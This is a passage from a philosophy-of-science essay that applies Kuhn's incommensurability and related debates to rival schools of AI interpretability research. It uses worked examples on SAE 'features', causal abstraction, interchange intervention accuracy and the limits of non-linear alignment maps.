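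Within one lexicon, Kuhn said, two kinds can't share members unless one contains the other. All dogs are animals, but no dog is a cat. He called this the no-overlap principle. Two lexicons are incommensurable at the points where a kind $A$ from one and a kind $B$ from the other break it:

$$A \cap B \neq \varnothing, \qquad A \not\subseteq B, \qquad B \not\subseteq A$$

Kuhn's best example is the word "planet". Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, counted the sun and moon as planets, along with Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus kept those last five, removed the sun and moon, and added the earth.

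Kuhn argues that scientists use kind terms to state laws, and so to form expectations about a kind's members. A follower of Ptolemy could write down Copernicus's list of planets and give it a name. But if he treated it as a kind alongside his own, Mars would belong to both, and he would have to expect it to travel around both the earth and the sun. He would have to reorganise his kinds rather than just add a new one, as zoologists would if they found an animal that was both a dog and a cat.

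This kind of failure is local. Both astronomers know which light in the sky is Mars and can measure its position on a given night. Kuhn says that evidence plays the same role for two communities wherever their lexicons agree, and that they always agree in a great many areas. But sentences like "planets travel around the sun" look the same in both lexicons and mean different things, so strong evidence for such a sentence in one lexicon may not be evidence for it in the other.

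### Bilinguals and new species

Kuhn once described historians of science as translators, but he later withdrew this. He decided that a historian who wants to understand an old text learns its language as a child or an anthropologist would, and that speaking two languages doesn't guarantee being able to translate between them. He borrowed an example from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings, including *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, but none of them covers exactly what English speakers call a mat. A French speaker can correctly describe any particular cat on any particular mat, but no single French sentence is true in all and only the situations where "the cat sat on the mat" is true.

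A bilingual can understand both communities, but she must remember which one she is talking to. If she uses one community's lexicon with the other, its members may misunderstand her without anyone noticing.

Kuhn also came to see specialisation as a source of incommensurability. In his 1990 lecture he compared scientific revolutions to the formation of new species. Specialties stay distinct because their members can't communicate fully with outsiders, much as species stay distinct because they don't interbreed. Even a field that begins as a bridge between two others, such as molecular biology, tends to become a third specialty with its own journals and departments. He suspected that this limit on communication was worth accepting, since separate lexicons might let the sciences as a whole solve a wider range of problems than one common lexicon could.

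That is a reason for division that Kitcher and Zollman didn't consider. They wanted communities to pursue several methods at once, while Kuhn thought that a community might need its own concepts to do its work at all. He had little evidence for this beyond the history of the sciences and an analogy with biology, and he offered it with "mixed feelings".

Scholars disagree about whether Kuhn's later notion of incommensurability covers neighbouring specialties. The Stanford Encyclopedia says it does. McDowell (2025) distinguishes incommensurability from the creation of new lexicons through specialisation. On his reading, incommensurability concerns the problems that a lexicon was developed to solve. The disagreement matters less for interpretability than it might, because its schools study the same models and often make claims about the same behaviour.

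### Davidson's objection

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that talk of untranslatable frameworks makes no clear sense. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To say that some people have a different conceptual scheme, we need evidence that they have one, which means evidence that they speak a language.
2. Our evidence is that we can interpret what they say. If we could interpret none of it, we would have no reason to think that it was a language.
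3. If we can interpret most of it, we have done so by assuming that the speakers are right about most things. We can put any remaining mismatch down to a difference in meaning or a difference in belief, and nothing forces us to choose.

He also pointed out that Kuhn managed to explain the old theories to modern readers in modern English.

Kuhn answered that interpreting is different from translating. A historian who explains Aristotle in English teaches her readers some of Aristotle's terms, so they learn part of a new language. Kuhn and Davidson are closer than they look on Davidson's second step, because Kuhn never defended wholly untranslatable schemes. He accepted that lexicons must overlap in major ways, or nobody could learn a second one.

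The third step is harder to answer. Suppose one researcher says that a model has a feature for refusing requests and another says it doesn't. They may mean different things by "feature", or one of them may be wrong about the model. We can't tell which from their statements alone, but we might find out by experiment.

The philosopher Howard Sankey argues in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* that people can compare the content of two theories without a translation, as long as their terms refer to some of the same things. Ptolemy and Copernicus both made predictions about Mars, even though they meant different things by "planet". In *Taxonomic Incommensurability*, Sankey suggests that even people who think science describes a world independent of our theories need not object to much in Kuhn's later thesis. Local incommensurability is a problem for communication and for some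 laws, but it leaves plenty of room for testing.

### Trading without agreeing

Peter Galison, a historian of physics, shifted attention from what scientists say about each other's theories to how they work together. In *Image and Logic* (1997) he described theorists, experimenters and instrument makers as separate cultures that meet in "trading zones". Peoples with different languages can trade goods without agreeing on what the goods mean, and they often develop a pidgin, a simplified shared language. In the radar laboratory at MIT during the Second World War, physicists and radio engineers found shared ways to calculate what a component would do to a signal, and the engineers didn't need to become field theorists to use them.

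Interpretability researchers from different schools often use one another's results without agreeing on what they mean. An NLP researcher can train a probe and give the direction it finds to someone who works on circuits, who can then add that direction to the model's activations and measure how the output changes. They need to agree on the model, the layer and the numbers that specify the direction, but not on whether the direction is a feature. Activation patching spread between the communities in much the same way.

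Kuhn could accept all of Galison's account. Trade takes place where two lexicons agree, and a pidgin that grows into a full language looks like one of Kuhn's new specialties. The account is still a useful correction, because it shows that groups can cooperate with far less mutual understanding than bilingualism requires. But trade works better for methods and data than for explanations. A researcher can use a file from another group without knowing what its sender thinks it explains, and using it that way doesn't test the sender's explanation.

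### Harel's argument from interdisciplinary work

Harel uses publication statistics to argue against Kuhn's 1962 account. He argues that if scientific traditions are incommensurable, research that integrates them must be extremely unproductive. Researchers would have to agree on a problem, learn each other's vocabulary and come to see the same things in the data, which he says would take an effort comparable to a second doctorate. But interdisciplinary research isn't extremely unproductive, so he concludes that the traditions are not incommensurable.

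His evidence for the second premise is broad. Larivière and colleagues (2015) counted 9.2 million interdisciplinary papers published from 2000 to 2012, and 41.2 per cent of all papers in that period cited work from at least five subdisciplines. About 70 per cent of the pairings of subdisciplines raised the citation impact of both. Leahey (2018) studied individual careers. When interdisciplinarity was measured by the distance between fields, researchers who did more of this work published 9.6 per cent fewer papers but received 6.2 per cent more citations. Two other measures showed no drop in papers. These effects are small, whereas one would expect large ones if each project required a second doctorate.

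A follower of Kuhn could reply that Harel states the thesis as a claim about every pair of traditions, while Kuhn, in a passage Harel quotes, says that a new tradition is "often" incommensurable with the old one. Many productive collaborations would refute the universal claim but not the weaker one. A follower of Kuhn could also point out that collaborators choose each other, and probably choose projects where their concepts already fit.

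The figures may also reflect trade in Galison's sense, since a paper can cite five subdisciplines because its authors borrowed an instrument from one and a dataset from another. Harel mentions a study by Porter and Rafols, which found that the number of disciplines papers cited grew by about 50 per cent between 1975 and 2005, while a score that also accounts for the distance between disciplines grew by mostly around 5 per cent. He doubts that distance should count, but it surely should if the worry is about concepts that don't fit together.

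The philosopher Vincenzo Politi has also objected that separate disciplines can't be incommensurable because they don't compete. Physicists and economists study different things, so their concepts never clash. Harel replies that for Kuhn, much of the difference comes from long training, which outsiders lack whether or not they are rivals. Harel's reading of Kuhn's 1962 book is fair, but it makes incommensurability hard to tell apart from ordinary ignorance.

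Harel deliberately sets aside Kuhn's later account, and he concedes that a weaker concept of incommensurability might be compatible with his data. Evidence from interpretability supports his case against the strong thesis. Researchers took activation patching from one community to another without having to train in a new field, and Christensen and Smith recovered a known circuit with a weight-based method. If the schools are incommensurable at all, it will be in their use of particular words.

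### Two ways to sort the same activations

"Feature" is the obvious word to test, and an example from Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, can be adapted to test it. They imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and must choose between the masculine article *el* and the feminine *la*. In its toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron causes the model to write *el*, but nobody could tell from the training data whether that neuron detects doctors or men.

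Suppose two teams study such a model. The first trains an SAE, finds a unit $U$ that is active on all the training sentences about men, and labels it "the masculine feature". The second decomposes the weights and finds a component $C$ that the model needs to write *el*. By "the masculine feature", this team means whatever property of the input makes the model use $C$. On the training sentences, $U$ is active exactly when the model needs $C$, so the teams seem to agree. They then try four new sentences.

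| Sentence | $U$ active? | $C$ needed? | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor is a man | Yes | Yes | *el* |
| The doctor is a woman | Yes | No | *la* |
| The nurse is a man | No | Yes | *el* |
| The nurse is a woman | No | No | *la* |

The first team's masculine feature is present in the activations for the two doctors, and the second team's is present in the activations for the two men. These groups share one member, but neither contains the other, which is the pattern in Kuhn's definition. The claim "The second sentence has the masculine feature" is therefore true in the first team's usage and false in the second's.

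A researcher who knew both frameworks could still test both claims without deciding what a feature is. She would record $U$ on all four sentences. Then she would delete $C$ and check that *el* disappears from the sentences about men while the other translations stay the same. She could also remove $U$'s contribution from the first sentence. If the model still writes *el*, then $U$ is not necessary for bringing $C$ into use in that sentence.

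She can do this because all the schools accept the same basic facts about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, emphasise how unusual this is. Researchers can measure every activation exactly, intervene wherever they like and repeat an experiment perfectly. Kuhn rejected the idea that scientists need a neutral observation language to compare theories. Interpretability researchers have something close to one anyway, although it consists of millions of numbers, with no indication of how to group them into meaningful parts.

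Her results would also show that the first team had simply mislabeled $U$, which detects doctors. Once the team relabels it, the overlap is harmless, since a sentence can be about both a doctor and a man, just as an apple can be both red and round. Kuhn's principle applies to kinds, but "doctor" and "man" are properties here, and one activation can have both. Many apparent clashes between interpretability schools are probably like this one.

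The better candidate for incommensurability is the general term "feature", when a school uses it for the basic unit of a network. Some of Kissane's SAEs had no good unit for the direction that controls refusal, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), that some SAE units have little effect on what the model does. The two senses of "feature" therefore overlap only partly, as the two lists of planets did. Some SAE units hardly count as features for someone who defines features by mechanisms, some properties that drive mechanisms have no SAE unit, and other things count as features in both senses.

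The schools' different uses of "feature" apparently do not prevent anyone from testing claims. A researcher who knows both uses can replace "the model has no refusal feature" with "no unit of this SAE is active mainly on requests that the model refuses, but adding a certain direction makes the model refuse". This version is longer, but both schools can check it. General claims are harder to translate. "This layer has more features than dimensions" is easy to satisfy if features are SAE units, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. If features are whatever activates the model's mechanisms, someone has to find out how many mechanisms there are.

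People sometimes conflate the senses of "feature". In a comment on a 2025 forum post, the researcher Adam Shai observed that those who call features the fundamental units of neural networks often mean representations, or perhaps SAE units, and assume that these matter to the model's computation. Kuhn warned bilinguals about this kind of confusion, which is a nuisance that careful writing can avoid.

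### Does mechanistic interpretability have a paradigm?

Shai was replying to Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). People often say that mechanistic interpretability (MI) is in what Kuhn called the pre-paradigmatic stage, when a new field has no agreed theory or body of facts. Sharkey, who helped develop both SAEs and parameter decomposition, thinks that MI has had a paradigm all along, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the tradition that explains thought using networks of simple units.

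He has a good deal of evidence. The ideas that networks represent things, that they spread a representation over many neurons and that they can add several representations together all predate MI, as do many of its methods. To find out what a neuron responds to, MI researchers look for the inputs that activate it most, as Hubel and Wiesel did with neurons in animals in 1959. Deleting part of a network resembles destroying or cooling part of a brain. Neuroscience and MI even count similar results as contributions. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 MI researchers reported one for Donald Trump in an artificial network.

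The opposing view, that MI lacks good paradigms, applies a stricter standard, under which a paradigm should explain the existing data well, apply to many different cases and give later researchers something to build on. The 2021 mathematical account of transformers arguably does all three, but it describes a model as products of enormous matrices, which is a bit like describing an animal by its chemistry. The hypothesis that models represent features as directions is less secure. A search for a direction may fail because the data are poor or because the model doesn't represent the property that way, so the hypothesis predicts little in advance. The superposition hypothesis still has rivals.

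These positions are compatible. Sharkey is also unhappy with the inherited paradigm, and says computational neuroscience hasn't made a huge amount of progress. He accepts that someone who sees MI as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what word people should use instead for a field that has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter. Most people who called the field "pre-paradigmatic" seem to have meant that.

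Shai asked what researchers should do differently depending on the answer. Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure the question was "very action-relevant". He might once have told mechanistic interpretability researchers to read more neuroscience. He now thinks this would have saved them some time, but not a huge amount.

If Sharkey is right about the inherited paradigm, then people who work on circuits, SAEs and parameter decomposition share most of their concepts and many of their standards, and their disputes are closer to those within one of Kuhn's paradigms. Shai made the same point by replacing parameters with activations in Sharkey's description of parameter decomposition and finding that it read just as well as a description of existing work. Sharkey agreed that the new approach keeps most of the older ideas, though he expects it to clear up confusion about words like "feature". MI shares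 less of this paradigm with explainable AI, whose practitioners needn't make claims about representations.

### Shared values, different judgements

Kuhn thought that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution still share some values. In a 1977 essay he listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He believed that these values guide the choice between theories but don't dictate it, because scientists can interpret or weigh the same value differently. Philosophers now call this methodological incommensurability, to distinguish it from the problem about kind terms.

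Suppose one circuit reproduces 90 per cent of a behaviour with 40 components and another reproduces 75 per cent with eight. Two researchers can accept all four numbers and still prefer different circuits. If someone finds a circuit that reproduces 90 per cent with eight components, both should prefer it, whatever weight they give to accuracy and simplicity. Shared values can therefore settle some comparisons and leave others open.

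Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to make such values precise enough for MI. In *Evaluating Explanations* they combine Kuhn's list with ideas from three other philosophical traditions and give most of the resulting "explanatory virtues" a formula. The accuracy of an explanation $E$ is $P(x_T \mid E)$, the probability it gives to the data that researchers used to develop it. Its fruitfulness is the same quantity for data they hadn't seen. An explanation has "co-explanation" if it makes the observations more probable together than it makes them separately:

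$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_T \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_{T,i} \mid E)}$$

Induction heads are a plausible case, because the same heads help with many tasks. From the physicist David Deutsch, they take the idea that a good explanation should be hard to vary. If $k(E)$ measures complexity, this means that no small edit to $E$ increases

$$\log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

An explanation fails if someone can change a detail without making it fit worse or become more complicated.

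Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate four methods by how well each takes account of the virtues. SAEs do well on accuracy, but units that barely affect the model are free parameters, which makes the explanations easy to vary. Circuits do well on causal testing and badly on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. Grouping similar inputs or activations into clusters doesn't provide a causal explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, in which researchers use an explanation to prove a minimum level of performance for the model. A better explanation should allow a higher guaranteed minimum, a shorter proof or both. Nobody yet knows how to produce useful proofs for much larger models.

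Even simplicity has several meanings in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework. One can count the things an explanation mentions, or measure how many bits it takes to write down. Suppose one SAE describes an activation with five active units out of 16 million, and another uses eight out of 1,000. The first uses fewer units. But it takes about 24 bits to pick one unit out of 16 million and about 10 bits to pick one out of 1,000, so naming the active units takes roughly 120 bits in the first case and 80 in the second, which makes the second simpler by that measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer description length and say that it solved several problems with SAEs, including how to choose the size of the dictionary. That is a reason to adopt it, but someone has to make the argument, because agreeing that simplicity is good doesn't determine how to measure it.

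A limitation of the formulas that matters more for comparing schools is that people must agree on what the data $x_T$ are before they can calculate $P(x_T \mid E)$. An SAE accounts for activations and a circuit accounts for outputs, so their accuracies are probabilities of different data. The framework also applies only to explanations that already qualify as MI. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require these to be about the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, be falsifiable and trace a step-by-step causal chain. A saliency map would fail the last requirement, so its simplicity and fruitfulness would never be assessed. The framework is reasonable for choosing between MI explanations, but it can't serve as a neutral standard for comparing MI with explainable AI.

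Lee and colleagues use fewer standards and compare a wider range of methods. They want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, so that developers can use them to evaluate models. Their four families of methods include concept bottleneck models, which predict expert-chosen concepts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then base their answer on those concepts.

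| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. Lee and colleagues support their case against SAEs well, citing Kissane's work on refusal and another study in which SAEs learned different units from the same data. They explain their ratings of probing in much less detail.

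The larger problem is that they score methods, but only particular claims can be falsifiable. "Attention shows why the model made this decision" may deserve three noes. But "This head gives most of its weight to the previous token" is easy to test and to repeat on new text, and the explanation of induction heads depends partly on such claims. Similarly, a probe's low accuracy on new data can count against the claim that a layer contains some piece of information.

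Both groups assessed SAEs for falsifiability and came to different conclusions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it as a strength of SAE explanations, which make predictions that researchers can check on new data. Lee and colleagues answer "maybe", because they want a stable causal unit whose removal has predictable effects, and SAE units often behave differently in different contexts. The two groups share the standard and much of the evidence. To get both to accept a claim about a particular unit, a researcher would have to test the claim on new data, predict what removing the unit should do in each of several contexts, and then remove it in each one.

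## Can a shared formal language translate one school's claims into another's?

A researcher who knows two frameworks can rewrite a disputed claim as a list of experiments that both schools accept, but she has to work out each rewriting herself. A shared formal language would give her rules for doing it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the most developed candidate, a theory meant as a common language for many methods, including activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and steering. The paper also connects the theory to attribution methods.

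### A network that adds three numbers

The theory treats both a network and an algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In the network, or low-level model $\mathcal{L}$, the variables are neurons and the weights determine the rules. The high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm that a researcher thinks the network implements.

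Take a network that receives three numbers and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and stores the result, $S$, before adding the third:

$$S = X_1 + X_2, \qquad Y = S + X_3$$

To connect the two models, the researcher needs an alignment. For each high-level variable, such as $S$, she chooses a group of neurons $\Pi_S$ and a map $\pi_S$ that converts their activations into a value of $S$. The groups can't overlap, and she ignores any neurons left over. Together the maps form a function $\tau$ that translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

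$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that the alignment covers. Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the state of the network under that intervention, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm. She should get the same answer whether she intervenes on the network and translates the result, or translates the intervention and runs the algorithm.

In practice she uses interchange interventions, which need a base input and a source input. Let the base be $(1,2,3)$ and the source $(4,5,6)$.

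1. In the algorithm, $S$ is 9 on the source. Putting that value into the base run gives $9 + 3 = 12$.
2. She runs the network on the source and records the activations of $\Pi_S$.
3. She runs the network on the base, but replaces the activations of $\Pi_S$ with the recorded ones.
4. If the hypothesis is right, the network outputs 12 instead of its usual 6.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such experiments in which the network and the algorithm agree:

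$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{(b,s)}\Big[\pi_Y\big(\mathcal{L}(b;\ \Pi_S \leftarrow h_S(s))\big) = \mathcal{H}(b;\ S \leftarrow S(s))\Big]$$

The pair $(b,s)$ is a randomly chosen base and source, $h_S(s)$ is the activations of $\Pi_S$ on the source, and $\pi_Y$ turns the network's output into a number. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA only measures whether the network and the algorithm give the same answers.

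One success does not establish which sum the neurons hold, because with these inputs the output would also be 12 if they held the sum of a different pair of numbers. A test with another source input distinguishes the possibilities.

| What the neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 + X_2$ | 12 | 13 |
| $X_2 + X_3$ | 12 | 16 |
| $X_1 + X_3$ | 12 | 15 |
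| $X_1$ only | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

In Geiger and colleagues' example, a network receives two pairs of shapes and must output true if both pairs match or both differ, and false otherwise. The algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two answers. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source, and 531,441 ways to combine it with two. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement the algorithm and confirmed that it passed. Nobody can run every combination on a language model, so researchers test a sample.

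IIA is also an average, so a hypothesis that fails badly on a few unusual pairs can score well. In 2019, Beckers and colleagues proposed judging an approximate abstraction by its largest error instead. This standard is closer to Bushnaq and colleagues' search for the most damaging deletions. Geiger and colleagues' general definition allows either choice, so two schools could state exactly how their standards differ and still disagree on which to use.

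A trained network rarely stores $S$ in its own group of neurons. Suppose two neurons encode two facts along directions rotated 20 degrees from the neurons' axes, so that each neuron carries a mixture of both. Swapping one neuron's activation would disturb both facts. The researcher can instead undo the rotation, swap one coordinate and rotate back. In general, she applies an invertible function $\phi$, the alignment map, to a layer's activations, makes the swap in the new coordinates and then applies $\phi^{-1}$. Distributed alignment search learns $\phi$ by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's.

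### How the other schools' claims translate

Abstraction discards information. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment amounts to ignoring some variables, merging others into one, and treating several values as the same value. They illustrate this with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. One hidden neuron holds $x_1 - x_2$ if that is positive, another holds $x_2 - x_1$ if that is positive, and a third holds $x_1 + x_2$. Half their total is the larger number. Ignoring the third neuron, merging the other two, and keeping only the sign of the difference leaves a readable algorithm that outputs $x_1$ if it is at least as large as $x_2$, and $x_2$ otherwise. The algorithm omits the size of the difference, which matters only for claims about that size.

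A claim based on a probe translates into part of an alignment. "This layer encodes $S$" becomes "some simple map gives $X_1 + X_2$ from this layer's activations on ordinary inputs", which involves no swap. If a layer just keeps the three numbers separately, a linear probe can read off $X_1 + X_2$ perfectly, even if the network later adds the last two numbers first. The translation preserves everything the probe established, which is only that the sum can be read from the layer's activations.

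Activation patching is already an interchange intervention, but it usually tests a vaguer hypothesis. If a researcher only checks whether the output moves away from 6, then 9, 12 and 100 all count as an effect. To turn her finding into a claim about $S$, she has to predict the exact output, which she may never have intended to do. She may also lose detail, because patching studies usually report how far a score moved, while IIA records only whether the final answer matched the prediction.

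An SAE provides new coordinates for the activations, and these are candidates for the variables in an alignment. Geiger and colleagues treat feature learning as a change of coordinates that preserves all the information, so the SAE's reconstruction error would have to be kept as an extra variable. One unit might be active when $S$ is 9 and another when $S$ is 3, and a researcher would have to group such units to swap $S$. The SAE also doesn't supply an algorithm. The translation loses the reason for choosing this dictionary over another, because the definition of abstraction doesn't require or favor having few active units.

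Attribution methods translate into a model with only an input and an output. For the input $(1,2,3)$, SHAP gives the three numbers scores of 1, 2 and 3 if it replaces the numbers it hides with zero. Every network that adds correctly gets these scores, whatever order it adds in. The translation therefore makes it obvious that an attribution researcher's scores of 1, 2 and 3 are compatible with a circuit researcher's finding of $X_1 + X_2$ inside the network.

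Geiger and colleagues don't include parameter decomposition in their list, but they define interventions broadly enough to include rewriting a variable's rule as well as fixing its value. Deleting a component of the weights rewrites rules, so the theory could probably express the claim that a network needs a certain component to compute $S$. It would have no equivalent for the requirement that the components add up to the original weights.

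### Saying what a claim is about

Most interpretability papers don't propose a complete algorithm, so causal abstraction asks more of them than they set out to do. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask for something more modest. They want every claim to state three things:

- The estimand, which is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could calculate it exactly.
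- The class of interventions, which is the set of changes to the model that the claim covers.
- The equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart.

In the addition example, after one experiment with the source $(4,5,6)$, the equivalence class contains all three ways of pairing the numbers. The source $(4,6,9)$ reduces the class to one pairing.

Joshi and colleagues combine this with computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, in which evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. For a model that refuses some requests, a researcher on the bottom rung asks whether certain activations predict refusal. On the middle rung, she asks whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. On the top rung, she takes one prompt that tricked the model into complying and asks which change would have made it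 refuse.

Consider the ordinary claim "this is the honesty feature". Suppose that a researcher has found a direction $v$ at layer 15 by comparing activations on honest and dishonest answers, and that adding it makes the model answer more test questions truthfully. Her estimand is the average change in the chance of a truthful answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[P(\text{truthful} \mid do(h := h + \alpha v),\, x) - P(\text{truthful} \mid x)\big]$$

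Here $x$ is a question, $h$ is the layer's activation, $\alpha$ is the strength of the push, and $do$ marks an intervention. Her class of interventions is adding $v$ at that layer, at the strengths she tried, on questions like those she tested. The equivalence class is harder to specify, because the direction might represent honesty, confidence, the encyclopedic tone that tends to go with true statements, or a mix of all three. Adding it might also push the model into a state that it never reaches when it answers honestly without intervention, and other directions might work just as well.

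The restated claim would be something like "adding $v$ at layer 15 makes answers to these questions more truthful, and we can't yet distinguish honesty from confidence". Researchers who define "feature" differently can all check it. To separate honesty from confidence, they can next test $v$ on questions where the honest answer is hesitant and the false one is confident. If $v$ still makes the answers more truthful, confidence becomes a much less likely explanation. If honesty and confidence rise and fall together in all the available data, no method can separate them without further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic.

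According to Joshi and colleagues, steering may only require finding the right group of directions, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires finding the individual element. Two SAEs whose lists of features conflict could therefore be equally good for steering if their features cover the same group of directions.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, the same team found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. The result partly reflects word choice, because the team assigned verbs such as "encodes" to rungs of the ladder. They acknowledge that many researchers use those verbs by convention, so someone who writes "encodes" might mean only "a probe can read".

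They may also be too pessimistic about the top rung, counterfactual claims, which they describe as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision because nobody can observe the same event both with and without a change. But a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt, alter one activation and look at the output. She still has to choose the alteration. Setting an activation to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt can give different answers to "would the model have refused without this?", so she has to specify which alteration her claim refers to.

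### Matching any algorithm to any network

The most serious objection to causal abstraction concerns the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, point out that the definition puts no limit on how complicated $\phi$ can be. They prove that without a limit, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

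1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, for every possible output there are some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for transformers before training, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice. The theorem covers only swaps of values that actual inputs can produce, but those are the swaps researchers make.

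The addition network shows roughly why it works. Suppose the network actually adds the last two numbers first. An unrestricted $\phi$ can identify the input from the activations, calculate $X_1 + X_2$ and write the sum in a slot labelled $S$. After the swap, the slot holds 9, and the other coordinates still identify the base as $(1,2,3)$. The inverse map can turn this combination into any activations that make the network output 12, and the third assumption guarantees that some exist. The experiment therefore succeeds every time, even though the map, rather than the network, computes $X_1 + X_2$.

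Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned, using a small three-layer network and a version of the matching-pairs task. With linear maps, IIA for two of the algorithms fell substantially in the third layer. Earlier researchers had taken this pattern as a sign of where the network keeps its variables. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps still reached over 80 per cent. A third algorithm, which copies the first input, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, which they attributed to the map still being too weak.

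They also studied language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and before training the match was perfect for all of them. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy from the start. A high IIA score can't show that a model implements an algorithm if a model that can't do the task gets the same score.

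### Who chooses the restriction?

The obvious reply is to require the map $\phi$ to be linear. The theorem then no longer applies, and the results look more sensible. For the largest Pythia model, accuracy with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that models represent information linearly, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so some of their accuracy may come from the maps rather than the model. And there is evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

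At present, whoever runs the experiment chooses which maps to allow, and the choice tends to follow their school's idea of a feature. Early work on causal abstraction swapped individual neurons. Later work used linear maps, which suit people who think of features as directions. Barez and colleagues, who allow a feature to be a curved structure, would need something more flexible. Researchers who disagree about what a feature is will therefore disagree about which maps to allow. The formalism can't settle that disagreement, but it does require them to write down their assumption, whereas they can use the word "feature" without doing so.

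NLP researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful enough classifier can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the activations. They proposed several ways to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy but never settled on one. Sutter and colleagues expect that researchers will have to decide case by case.

Some checks don't require agreement about features. Researchers can train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If it does equally well there, its success on the trained network is no evidence about what training produced. They can also test the map on material that differs from its training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, although their maps had worked on new sentences in other tests. Neither check is conclusive. A map might fail on an untrained network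 and still do part of the calculation itself when a trained network has arranged the information conveniently. But a result that passes both checks should count as some evidence even for a researcher who would have chosen a different kind of map.

### Starting from people instead of causes

Neither causal abstraction nor the list of three items has a place for the person who receives the explanation, which matters a good deal in explainable AI (XAI). Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, start from that person. They define an interpretable model by four symmetries, meaning properties that survive translation between the model's terms and a user's:

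- The user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
- The model keeps only the information that is relevant to the task.
- The model's variables mean the same as the user's words.
- The model has a structure that the user can reason about.

The first one resembles the condition for causal abstraction, with the user's mental model $f_u$ in place of the algorithm:

$$\tau_Y(f(x)) = f_u(\tau_X(x))$$

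For a model to be interpretable to a user, translating the model's answer into the user's terms should give the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. Suppose a model tends to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A student who can think only in weighted sums can't reproduce that, but a researcher who can handle an extra condition can, so the model is interpretable to the researcher and not to the student.

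This works more as a standard for judging schools than as a way of translating between them. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that traditional attribution methods fail this standard because they work with the full input rather than a compressed version of it. They conclude that SAEs also fail, because nothing ensures that the path from their units to the output has a structure the user can follow. This verdict is of little use to someone studying an existing language model. Joshi and colleagues add that a definition built around human concepts may lead researchers to overlook structure that affects a model's behaviour but doesn't fit those concepts.

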